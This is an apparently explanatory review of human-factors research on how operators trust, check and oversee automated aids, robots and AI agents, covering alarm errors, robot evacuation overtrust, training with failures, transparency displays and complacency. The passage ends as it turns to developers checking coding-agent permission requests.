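An alarm can miss a problem or report one that isn't there. In theory, operators learn from false alarms to ignore the alarm when it sounds, and from misses not to relax when it is silent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested this with 32 students, who performed a tracking task while an aid helped them monitor a system for faults. Misses seemed to affect only how far the students relaxed while the aid was silent. False alarms affected both this and how the students responded to alarms, and harmed their overall performance more than misses did.

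In their second study, Madhavan and colleagues found that the same two kinds of error had similar effects on easy trials. Workload may explain why Dixon's results differed, because a false alarm in that experiment pulled students away from their tracking. The harbour operator is similarly busy, so false alarms would probably take more of her attention than misses, though one missed boat could still do more damage than a dozen false alarms.

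### Knowing why or how often a machine errs

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies with students at Cameron University. The students used an automated aid to help them decide whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. At first they considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when that trust was unwarranted.

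An explanation can do this without helping the operator spot wrong answers. If it only makes errors seem understandable, it shifts her bias, as the more persuasive display did in the harbour. To improve her sensitivity, it has to describe something she can check. For example, if she knows that an aid mistakes shadows for people, she can look for shadows in the slide.

Knowing a teammate's error rate may also improve operators' trust calibration more than their decisions. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) reports further results from the experiment with four uncrewed aircraft, in which operators who knew each aircraft's accuracy learned to trust the faulty one less. Uninformed operators trusted and checked all four about equally. Yet when one aircraft was faulty, the informed operators identified targets only slightly more accurately than the uninformed ones.

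### The robot guide in the fire

In one well-known experiment, watching a robot fail made no visible difference to what people did next. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*) asked volunteers to follow a robot to a conference room. The robot was labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and controlled by a hidden researcher. It guided half of the 26 people in the main experiment badly. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), it led people into the wrong room and drove around in a circle twice before finding the right one.

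While the volunteers sat behind a closed door with a survey and a magazine article, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. The volunteers opened the door and saw the smoke and the robot, now lit up in red and pointing with white arms. All 26 followed the robot's directions to an exit at the back of the building instead of leaving through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

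Another 16 volunteers took part in smaller variations. For some, the robot stopped moving on the way to the room and an experimenter said it had broken down, but they still followed its directions in the fire. Volunteers questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and some obeyed even when it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture.

The Georgia Tech researchers call people's reliance on the robot in the staged fire overtrust. In *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner (2024) still holds that people tend to overtrust robots and rely on them when they shouldn't. The staged-fire result is hard to reconcile with an earlier navigation experiment. In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette and Wagner (2015) found that people lost significant trust after a single failure. The researchers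 suspect that people in the staged fire, who had little time to think, saw the robot as an authority figure.

Most of the volunteers arguably behaved reasonably. Smoke filled the way they had come in, and the robot pointed to another exit. Trouble finding a conference room is weak evidence about whether a robot can locate the fire exits, and a person might well assume that an emergency guide is linked to the alarm system. The main experiment measured how often people accepted advice that was apparently right, but not how often they would accept wrong advice, because the robot gave none during the fire.

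The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered. The participants may have followed the robot because they knew they weren't in danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. In any of these cases, following the robot is weak evidence that they trusted it.

The dark room is better evidence of overtrust, since that advice was visibly bad, but it comes from a handful of people. The unanimous result is also less solid than it sounds, because only 13 people in the main experiment had seen the robot guide badly. If one person in five would normally refuse to follow such a robot, all 13 would still follow it about one time in 18. The experiment does show that a bad first impression doesn't reliably make people cautious later, when they are in a hurry and the machine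 seems to be doing its proper job.

### Practising with automation that fails

If seeing a failure can make people more careful, trainers might arrange some failures in advance. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tried this on 24 engineering students, using an earlier version of the life-support simulation. They warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. Half the students also practised with an aid that failed to report two out of ten faults, while the other half practised with one that worked perfectly.

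In the 100-minute test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Among students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had practised with misses. The practised group had also called up more information while everything seemed fine, at about 19 mouse clicks a minute compared with 14.

Practice with misses didn't protect the students against wrong diagnoses. When the aid's last diagnosis of the session was wrong, 74% of the students accepted it, whether or not they had practised with misses. Both groups had been checking only about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. The warned group had caught up on misses, though, apparently because a single miss on the job had taught them what the others learned in training. When the aid missed another fault, 22% of the warned group failed to notice, compared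 with 18% of the practised group.

Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment from the same laboratory in which students practised with wrong diagnoses instead. These students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent. In a later experiment, 45 participants each trained for three and a half hours on a simulated plant whose automation either was reliable, tended to miss faults or tended to misdiagnose them. A week later, they all met both kinds of failure in a three-hour test. Those who had trained with misses were very likely to go along with a wrong diagnosis. The differences in trust that training had produced disappeared during the test.

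The benefit of practising with the right kind of failure seems to last at least an afternoon. In the study by Reichenbach and colleagues, 44 of the 88 students saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Two of them accepted another wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had seen no failure. By an exact test, chance alone would produce a split this uneven about one time in 20, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. On the longer schedule, students who had seen the early failure checked 97% of the relevant readings, against 92% for the others, and they kept checking even as their trust recovered.

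*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that even experts have automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's advice replace one's own checking, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The experiments fit that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", because practice made some errors rarer but didn't get rid of them. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) also notes that a minority of people accept wrong advice after looking at all the information that contradicts it, and more checking won't help them.

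These students learned only which of the aid's jobs could go wrong. If they had simply become warier, those who had seen misses would also have checked the diagnoses more carefully, and they didn't. The results don't show that the students learned to recognise the conditions in which the aid would fail, as the harbour operator would need to do with fog.

The four-aircraft experiment seems to point the other way, because one faulty aircraft lowered trust in the three good ones. Perhaps operators see an alarm and a diagnosis as separate jobs, but four similar aircraft as a single system. The practical lesson from Bahner and colleagues is that training should include failures of every function. A harbour crew that had practised only with boats the teammate missed might be no better at catching a bad plan.

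### Training a team to expect failures

In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) studied teams rather than single operators. Each of the 30 teams flew a simulated drone and photographed targets. Two volunteers on each team, a navigator and a photographer, communicated by text with a pilot they believed to be a computer program. The pilot was actually a researcher in another room following a script.

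Ten teams received each kind of training, which took a little over an hour. Control training covered the basic tasks. In coordination training, the pilot also set an example during the practice mission by sending or requesting essential information after 20 seconds instead of 60. In calibration training, the researchers said that the agent was still in development and prone to malfunctions, and that people would have to be persistent with it. During practice, the agent was slow to answer a message, and a researcher prompted the team to resend it.

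The teams then flew five 40-minute missions. The first went smoothly, and each of the others included two failures. Some were equipment failures, such as a blank display or a broken message link. In others, the agent misunderstood messages or applied the wrong speed and altitude. In the last mission, a simulated cyberattack made the agent fly towards an enemy waypoint while falsely reporting that it was on course.

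| Compared with control training | Coordination training | Calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteering information rather than waiting for requests | Better | No clear difference |
| Efficiency in photographing targets | Better | No clear difference |
| Overcoming the agent's failures | Better | No clear difference |
| Overcoming equipment failures | No clear difference | No clear difference |
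| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" after the last mission | No clear difference | Higher |
| Longer trust questionnaire | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Coordination training helped with the agent's failures, but neither coordination nor calibration training helped with equipment failures. Johnson and colleagues had expected calibration training to help with the agent's failures and coordination training to help with equipment failures. They suggest that equipment failures required improvisation, such as sending a message through a different teammate, whereas coordination training had drilled one routine. For most of the agent's failures, teammates only had to keep supplying accurate information until the agent used it properly.

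The trust result is harder to interpret. Calibration training was supposed to lower expectations so that later failures would be less of a shock. In the teams that received it, trust held steady from the first mission to the last and finished higher than in either of the other groups. But their trust wasn't necessarily well calibrated, because by the end the agent had repeatedly misunderstood its teammates and sent them false reports during a hijacking. A drop in trust might have been more accurate. The groups also did not differ significantly in trust after the first mission, when lower expectations should have been easiest to see.

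Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that these teams had little chance to benefit from better calibration. Only the agent, as pilot, could steer the drone, so its teammates had to work with it or give up. A fairer test would let the navigator take over the controls, and would make the agent fail under a recognisable condition. Researchers could then see whether trained teams take over only when that condition appears, or have just become warier and take over more often whether it appears or not.

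## What transparency displays show and when they help

An operator who wants to step in only when her teammate is about to fail needs evidence about its current plan, which training can't provide in advance. Transparency displays are meant to provide it during the mission by showing what the teammate is doing, why, and what outcome it predicts. If such a display works, the harbour operator should get better at telling good plans from bad ones, not just accept more of both as she did with the bold frame.

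### Three levels on one screen

Many experiments on these displays follow a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, based it partly on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together, and projects what will happen next. Endsley's levels describe what a person knows about the world. The levels in the Army model describe what an interface should show about an agent:

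- Level 1 is the agent's current state, its goal and the action it proposes.
- Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 is what it expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain those predictions are.

Chen and colleagues apply the model to IMPACT, a prototype screen that lets one operator supervise a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. The operator calls a "play", a ready-made manoeuvre, and the software works out how to perform it. Suppose the harbour operator has this screen and the agent has just proposed Plan A.

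With Level 1 information, the operator sees a map with the routes of the two aircraft, the goal of the play, and each vehicle's role, fuel, speed and altitude. She knows what the agent plans to do, but she has to work out for herself why it chose the aircraft over the surface vehicle.

Level 2 shows her the agent's reasons. Vehicles that suit the job better have larger icons, so she can see why the agent passed over one that was closer. A grid of blocks shows each vehicle's fuel, with a red line at the level where it must refuel and highlighted blocks for the amount Plan A would burn. The screen also shows the weather and terrain that the agent allowed for. If fog isn't among them, the agent evidently planned without it, which answers the question the radio report raised.

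At Level 3, a timeline shows the aircraft arriving in six minutes, next to an estimate of the plan's chance of success. A colour-coded list shows how reliable each of the agent's inputs is, so an old weather report might appear in red. A wide band around a route means the aircraft may not follow the route exactly.

These levels don't have to build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the expected outcome. They also don't expect transparency always to raise trust. An operator who learns from the display that her agent is unreliable should trust it less, so a higher trust rating doesn't by itself show that a display is good. They warn that workload may rise because every addition gives her more to read, although the agent can offset some of this by doing calculations she would otherwise do in her head.

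Uncertainty is the hardest thing to show. A rise in the chance of success from 95% to 99% looks small, even though the odds go from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues recommend ranges and graphics over bare probabilities, but say the research on this is far from clear. In one air traffic experiment they describe, colours and symbols showing the noise around the automation's key variables helped people more than the automation's own probability estimate did. Adding the aircraft's projected paths to that display didn't significantly improve accuracy.

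### Testing the planning screen

The IMPACT researchers tested three versions of their display on 53 students. For each mission, the agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as the alternative. The recommendation was correct in five of eight missions, so a student who always accepted it would have been right 63% of the time.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes the displays. Even the simplest gave some reasoning, such as that one vehicle was the fastest aircraft available. A fuller version projected how well each plan would do on time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage. The fullest also showed what the agent was unsure of and what it had assumed, such as that a search would find a missing man quickly. Showing an assumption like that helps because the operator may know something that contradicts it.

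The students made more correct decisions as transparency increased. They didn't report a higher workload, but they took a few seconds longer to respond. The harbour operator could probably spare a few seconds of her half minute, but not if several boats arrived at once.

In *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, an earlier paper from the same team, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017) also found that transparency helped performance, but warned that showing uncertainty might make people trust the system less and find it less usable. When an agent is wrong in three missions out of eight, some loss of trust may be appropriate. A companion study compared critical and complimentary agents, but its analysis covered only 26 people, so it is weak evidence for how an agent should talk.

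An earlier experiment by Mercado and colleagues shows more clearly where the improvement comes from. Their participants also chose between two plans for a group of vehicles, and Bhaskara reports how often they accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice. The sensitivity (d') and bias (c) scores here come from those averages, so they are approximate.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d' | c |
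|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% | 0.83 | −0.29 |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 1.57 | −0.34 |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 2.10 | −0.17 |

Sensitivity more than doubled while bias changed little, as a designer would hope. People became better at telling right advice from wrong, rather than just more agreeable. Reasons helped them both accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Statements of uncertainty, such as that fog might affect a vehicle's speed, helped them reject wrong advice but added almost nothing to their acceptance of right advice.

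More information can also undo the benefit, even when it seems relevant. In an experiment by Wright and colleagues that Bhaskara reviews, participants guided a convoy while an agent suggested route changes. They accepted less wrong advice when the agent gave its reason, such as dense fog. When the agent also said how old the fog report was, the improvement disappeared. Participants had to decide for themselves how much to rely on a one-hour-old report, and the researchers thought the added detail had made the situation more ambiguous. With a colour code for reliability, participants would not have had to make that judgement.

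### An adviser that shows its working

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, ran a larger experiment on 131 students. Each student completed 200 missions, choosing the better of two vehicles within 25 seconds. The vehicles had scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily outsiders could discover them, and each mission weighted these scores differently. Rain and other conditions along the route changed the scores. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle as Plan A and was right 75% of the time.

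In every mission, students saw how the adviser had weighted the three scores. In half of them, they also saw which vehicle it rated better on each score, and bar graphs of its calculations with a symbol for every condition it had included. When the adviser was wrong, it had overlooked a condition, miscalculated its effect, or both. An overlooked condition still appeared on the map, but its symbol was missing from the graph. In the harbour, the map would show fog that the agent had left out of its calculations. Some correct recommendations also contained harmless errors, so that students couldn't simply reject every plan with a mistake in it.

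With the fuller display, students made correct decisions faster, reported less workload, and rated the adviser as more trustworthy and easier to use. They were also better at telling right advice from wrong, but only because they accepted more of the right advice. They rejected wrong advice no more often than before, even though the graphs now showed the mistakes.

Tatasciore and colleagues also report a stronger bias towards agreeing with the adviser, but this doesn't necessarily mean that operators accept more wrong advice. Suppose a new display leads the harbour operator to accept 73 of the 75 right plans instead of 70, while she still rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones. Her d' rises from 1.75 to 2.19 and her c falls from −0.62 to −0.84. The lower c indicates a stronger bias towards accepting, although she has made three more correct decisions and accepted no more wrong plans. c always falls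 when acceptance of right advice rises and acceptance of wrong advice stays the same.

Still, it's disappointing that a display that clearly showed the errors didn't help people catch them. One possible reason, which the experiment didn't test, is that confirming a plan takes less effort than finding fault with it. A student who already leaned towards Plan A could see at a glance that the graphs supported it, but had to compare the graphs with the map to find a missing symbol. Later work suggests that attention matters. In *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), a fuller display improved accuracy for people with better control of their attention but not for the others.

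Telling people to check a display more carefully doesn't seem to help. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* describes another vehicle experiment in which the fuller display again improved decisions. Whenever some participants' trust was inappropriate, they also received feedback telling them so and instructing them to take their time and check the display carefully. This feedback did not make their use of the advice more accurate.

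### Stating the adviser's confidence

In the experiment with 131 students, the adviser also gave about half of them a confidence rating with each recommendation. The students learned in training that "highly confident" meant a 90% chance of being right and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. Overall, the ratings made no difference to the students' accuracy, speed, workload or trust.

The students did use the information. When the adviser was only somewhat confident, they accepted less of its advice, whether right or wrong, and took longer to decide. When it was highly confident, they accepted more of its advice, right or wrong, and decided faster. The two kinds of message were equally common, so the effects roughly cancelled out. The fuller display didn't change this pattern, although Tatasciore and colleagues had hoped that low confidence would prompt students to study the graphs more closely.

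Even perfect use of the confidence statements would have helped the operators only slightly. With a 75% reliable adviser, an operator with a d' of 1.75 and the best possible bias decides correctly about 85 times in 100. If she also knew which plans had a 90% chance of being right and which had 60%, and used the best bias for each, she would decide correctly about 87 times.

Stated confidence is more useful when low confidence means that the advice is probably wrong. McGuirl and Sarter gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on their aircraft. It was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% of the time when it was low. If high and low confidence were equally common, a pilot who accepted all the high-confidence advice and rejected the rest would be right 82% of the time, compared with 57% for accepting everything. The same rule would have made the students right 65% of the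 time, compared with 75% for accepting everything. Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence followed wrong advice less than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But some of them rejected all low-confidence advice, including the quarter that was right.

Transparency displays don't help when the system lacks relevant information and can't detect the gap. If the harbour agent has no data about the fog, it may report high confidence in Plan A because it hasn't accounted for the fog that makes the plan bad.

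### When people agree more with wrong advice

Tatasciore and colleagues cite several vehicle experiments that cast doubt on the idea that explanations improve checking. The clearest is a 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues, in which greater transparency made people less likely to reject wrong advice and worse at telling it from right advice. Two other studies, by Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft and by Tatasciore and Loft, found the milder pattern seen with the 131 students: people got better at telling right advice from wrong, but mainly because they accepted more of the right advice.

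Gegoff and colleagues told participants before each block of missions how reliable the adviser would be. Transparency helped them reject wrong advice when they expected a less reliable adviser, but not when they expected a highly reliable one. In the latter case, participants may have felt little need to examine the reasoning of a system that was nearly always right. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, similarly found that people verified the automation less often when it was more transparent, and their decisions became no more accurate.

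An operator can reasonably check less when a display already shows the relevant facts, but she might also treat the presence of an explanation as a substitute for reading it. In one virtual military mission with 82 participants, a robot left the agreed route. People's trust fell when it gave no explanation and held steady when it gave one. The effect of a good or bad outcome on trust was the same with or without the explanation. Continuing to trust a teammate that has a good reason for changing the plan is reasonable, but the result doesn't show that people could tell a good reason from a poor one.

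### Army aviators and control handoffs

The results from US Army aviators look much less favourable. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, on a desktop simulator. The aviators had to do four tasks at once: put out warning lights, retune radios when they heard their callsign, keep a moving circle on a target, and balance the fuel in two tanks. Automation could take over any of these tasks and did each about as well as a novice, or slightly better.

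A program estimated each aviator's workload from what was happening in the simulation. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the system moved to automate a task, and when it fell below a lower limit, the system moved to return one to the aviator. Each aviator flew four ten-minute sessions, which combined two displays with two kinds of handoff. The transparent display had a panel with the workload estimate, the limits that triggered a handoff, and controls for adjusting how the system decided. The opaque display had only the switches for the automation. In voluntary handoffs, a switch changed colour to suggest a change, and the aviator decided whether to make it. In forced handoffs, the system made the change and the aviator could not overrule it.

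Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparency raised workload, harmed multitasking and lowered situation awareness, and that trust depended mainly on whether handoffs were voluntary. For demanding flights, they recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoffs, and they would keep transparency for training or make it available on request. Their averages support only part of this. They reversed the performance scores so that higher numbers meant more workload. This report restores the original direction, so higher numbers mean better performance.

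| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating after the session (0–100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning lights score | 64 | 67 | 68 | 67 |
| Communications score | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
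| Trust in the system's performance (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Share of gaze on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

The aviators' own workload ratings hardly differed between the displays. The claim that transparency raised workload comes from a statistical test on ten measures combined, which shows that something changed. Only two of the ten, multitasking efficiency and the warning lights score, differed significantly when tested separately, and both were better with the transparent display. Vogl and colleagues describe them as worse, apparently because they forgot they had reversed the scores. Unless the table is wrong, the experiment doesn't show that transparency made the work harder.

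The evidence on situation awareness is mixed. The simulation was paused at intervals so that the aviators could answer questions measuring it. Their comprehension was lower with the transparent display, mostly when handoffs were forced. Their projection scores more than doubled on average, although Vogl and colleagues report that projection, like comprehension, was better with the opaque display. One of the projection questions was how many seconds remained until the next workload rating, which is quite different from predicting what will happen next in a mission.

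The case for voluntary handoffs is stronger. Comprehension averaged 0.84 with them and 0.64 without, and the communications score averaged 69 versus 44. Some of the gain in comprehension may come from the questions. One asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round, which was easier to answer for an aviator who had flipped the switches herself. That knowledge is still useful, because a pilot who doesn't know which tasks are hers may leave one undone.

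The trust result is based largely on where the aviators looked. The type of handoff made no significant difference to their trust ratings, but they watched the fuel task longer while it was automated if the system had forced the change. This was the only measure of trust that differed significantly when tested alone. Vogl and colleagues interpret the extra watching as distrust, but it could equally be preparation, since the aviators might get the fuel task back without warning.

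They also describe trust under voluntary handoffs as better calibrated, but their design couldn't establish this. The automation was equally reliable in every session, so the experiment couldn't show whether the aviators' trust changed with its reliability. It also didn't test forced handoffs when they are most useful, which is when an operator is incapacitated or too slow to respond.

### Why the results differ

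The students' and aviators' results conflict less once the aviators' scores are read in the correct direction. The remaining conflict is a drop in comprehension with the transparent display, which several differences between the studies could explain.

Task load could explain why the results differed, because the aviators had four things to do at once and the 131 students had one. But when Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft gave participants other work alongside the vehicle missions, the fuller display still improved their use of advice without slowing them down or raising their reported workload. Load may matter more when the extra information isn't about the task at hand.

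Expertise doesn't explain much about when transparency helps. Tatasciore and colleagues note that experiments with specialists in driving, military, nuclear and maritime settings have generally found better performance with transparency. These include *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), which reports tests of that principle on a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. However, specialists often work differently from students. They supervise automation and intervene if necessary, instead of judging one recommendation after another. Transparency across a whole plant can also change who does what in the control room, and a test of a single display would miss those effects. When decisions must be made within seconds, even a skilled operator may not have time to read an explanation. Tatasciore and colleagues urge care with transparency in time-critical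 work, citing *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, in which van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 professional navigators interpret information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system.

The design of the displays seems the best explanation. The students' graphs did arithmetic that the students would otherwise have had to do themselves, and every bar was relevant to their choice. The aviators' panel gave the system's reasons for switching a task on or off. It didn't help them tune a radio or balance a tank, and it gave them one more thing to look at. Comprehension was lowest under forced handoffs, when they couldn't act on the panel's information. In the harbour, the equivalent would be a panel explaining why the agent had decided that the operator was overworked, when she needs to know whether it has allowed for the fog.

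The Army study was small enough to miss real effects. If transparency improved some measure as much as it improved the students' sensitivity, an experiment with 24 people would have only about an even chance of detecting it. The lack of a significant difference in workload or trust ratings is therefore weak evidence that the displays were equivalent. But a small sample can't explain large differences in the wrong direction, so it isn't a good reason to ignore the drop in comprehension.

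### What the reviews agree on

Bhaskara's review covered five early studies. Showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but also showing its predictions or uncertainty didn't reliably improve it further. Transparency had no effect on reported workload in any of the three studies that measured it. The results are hard to compare partly because "high transparency" meant predicted outcomes in some experiments, uncertainty in another and the age of a report in yet another. So a study that found high transparency raised trust doesn't necessarily contradict one that found no such effect.

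According to Tatasciore and colleagues, three later reviews of the wider literature indicate that transparency can go with more accurate use of automation, without making decisions slower or the work feel harder. The first is by Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft (2020), and the second is a meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023). The third, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024), focused on safety-critical work.

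Rajabiyazdi is more sceptical. Two of those reviews are narrative, summarising studies in words, whereas *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023) combined results statistically. The ten studies in one of its analyses did not justify the conclusion that transparency improves task performance on average. Rajabiyazdi also ran an experiment in which 24 people used a machine-learning system that advised on maintenance, and found no evidence that giving a rationale made them rely on it better. TorCHI, a Toronto group for researchers and designers of computer interfaces, summarised a talk on this work in which the speaker argued that different ways of building transparency had led to contradictory results even in similar settings.

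Transparency may have an effect even if the average is inconclusive. If some displays help and others hinder, the average can be close to zero, and ten studies may be too few to distinguish it from zero anyway. According to the favourable reviews, transparency can help, while Rajabiyazdi says that nobody should assume it will. Both can be true, and in either case a design team has to test its own display.

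Such a test needs many missions in which the agent is wrong. With only three wrong plans in eight missions, a single decision changes the rate at which an operator rejects wrong plans by 33 percentage points.

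## Why people stop checking a teammate that is usually right

In most real jobs a good agent seldom produces a wrong plan, so its mistakes are hard to study and hard for an operator to keep looking for. Suppose the harbour agent improves until only one plan in 100 is wrong, and a proper check takes the operator 20 seconds. She will spend an average of about 33 minutes checking plans for each mistake she could catch. Researchers call it complacency when an operator checks an automated system less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant.

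### How checking fades

Her early checks will probably find nothing. If one plan in 100 is wrong, she has a 61% chance of finding no mistakes in the first 50. That result is only weak evidence that the agent is so reliable, because an agent that was wrong 5% of the time would also make no mistakes in 50 plans about once in 13 tries. But by then she has spent 17 minutes on checks, and none of them has changed what she did.

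The harbour operator also has other work to do. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Earlier researchers had mostly treated complacency and automation bias as separate problems, but the review explains both through attention. On this account, the operator can check the agent less without deciding to trust it more. She looks at it last because the radio and the other vehicles require her immediate attention and the agent apparently doesn't.

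When she checks less, she finds fewer of the agent's mistakes. If she checks one plan in five, she'll catch a mistake about once in 500 plans, and some of the mistakes she misses will look like successes. In Guo and Yang's model, mistaking a failure for a success would raise her trust. The agent therefore seems more reliable to her as she checks less, until a mistake does enough damage for her to notice, as happened to the crew of the *Royal Majesty* when the ship ran aground.

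When she stops checking plans, she also becomes less aware of the situation. Checking a plan tells her where the vehicles are, how much fuel they have and what the weather is doing, all of which she needs to know if she has to take over. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a research review, found that drivers who turned to other tasks also became less aware of the situation than people driving manually. This happened with both kinds of automation, although only highly automated driving lets the driver look away from the road.

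Giving the job back to the operator from time to time can prevent some of this. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer model of human performance that reproduces both the decline in monitoring and the effect of returning control. Practicing with failures, as in the life-support experiments, also helps to some extent.

### When checking less is sensible

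Someone who checks less isn't necessarily complacent, since an operator who inspected every plan from a nearly perfect agent would neglect everything else. A check is worth making when

chance of an error × chance of catching it × damage avoided > cost of the check

A software developer might have an AI agent that asks permission before running each command. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, and a careful 15-second reading catches four out of five dangerous commands, she would spend about 52 hours reading for each one she caught. That time would be well spent if the command would have wiped her company's customer records, but not if it would have deleted a scratch file. A sensible developer might skim most prompts and read closely only when she couldn't undo the result.

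A missed error therefore doesn't prove complacency. If the best policy is to check half the plans, about half the errors will get through even if the operator follows it perfectly. Researchers have to measure the checking and compare it with some standard. Bahner and colleagues did this for their students' checks of diagnoses, but their standard was checking everything needed to be sure, which may have been more checking than was worthwhile.

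The case for skipping checks depends on the operator knowing roughly how often the teammate is wrong and how much harm an error would do, which is hard to learn when errors are rare. She may also have formed her estimate in clear weather and be relying on it in fog. And often one person saves time by skipping a check while someone else bears the harm of a missed error. If a developer saves 15 seconds but her employer could lose customer records, skipping the check can be a reasonable choice for her and a bad one for the company.

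The formula also doesn't account for the side benefit of keeping the operator informed enough to take over, which checking provides. Experiments that vary how much of a job is automated give some idea of how much this matters.

### More automation, harder falls

Researchers describe a system's degree of automation by which parts of a task it does and how fully it does them. The parts are gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A harbour agent that only highlights an unknown boat has a low degree of automation. One that recommends a plan has a higher degree, and one that launches an aircraft itself has a higher degree still.

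In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey published the main evidence, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a later defence of it by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, compares the pattern to trees, which fall harder the higher they are. More automation went with better performance and lower workload while the automation worked, but with worse performance when it failed. More automation also went with poorer situation awareness.

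The 18 experiments measured such different things that the researchers turned every result into ranks. They ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and separately by performance, counting two conditions as tied unless they differed significantly. They calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. It is 1 if performance rose with every step up in automation, −1 if it fell with every step, and 0 if there was no trend.

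| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance when the operator had to take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit is better established than the harm. Only nine experiments tested a takeover, and in five of them performance got worse with more automation. The method also discards the size of each effect, so a tau of −1 could mean that operators took two seconds longer or lost the aircraft.

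The harm looked worst when the automation went from interpreting information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that covered this change, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for takeovers, but the second figure seems to rest on just two experiments, both of which Onnasch and Manzey co-wrote. The idea is still plausible, because an operator who has to choose between Plan A and Plan B learns things about the mission that she wouldn't learn by watching the agent choose.

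The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) looked for the same pattern in licensed nuclear operating crews working through realistic procedures on a full plant simulator. The crews' situation awareness improved with more automation, and the study found no effect on workload or on performance when something failed. Jamieson and Skraaning had already argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that results from simple tasks therefore can't predict how people will perform in a control room.

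In their reply, Wickens and colleagues point out that the automation in this study, a computer system that guided crews through procedures, never failed. The fault was in a plant valve. An assistant that keeps working might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve, and a more capable one might help more. The situation awareness test measured whether crews knew which plant readings were important, but to take over they would need to know the readings themselves. Each condition had only eight crews. Crews also reported more trouble with being out of the loop as automation increased.

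Wickens and colleagues conclude that the question remains open for real work, which seems right. The nuclear study is weak evidence against the pattern, and the meta-analysis is weak evidence about professionals. Crews who rehearse takeovers may cope better than students. But an experiment usually has to fit its failures into an hour or two, and a plant operator who has gone a year without a failure has had much longer to stop checking.

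### A dangerous command among routine ones

Developers who use coding agents face the problem more directly, because an agent may ask permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic, the AI company that makes this coding agent, reports an experiment on how well people check these requests.

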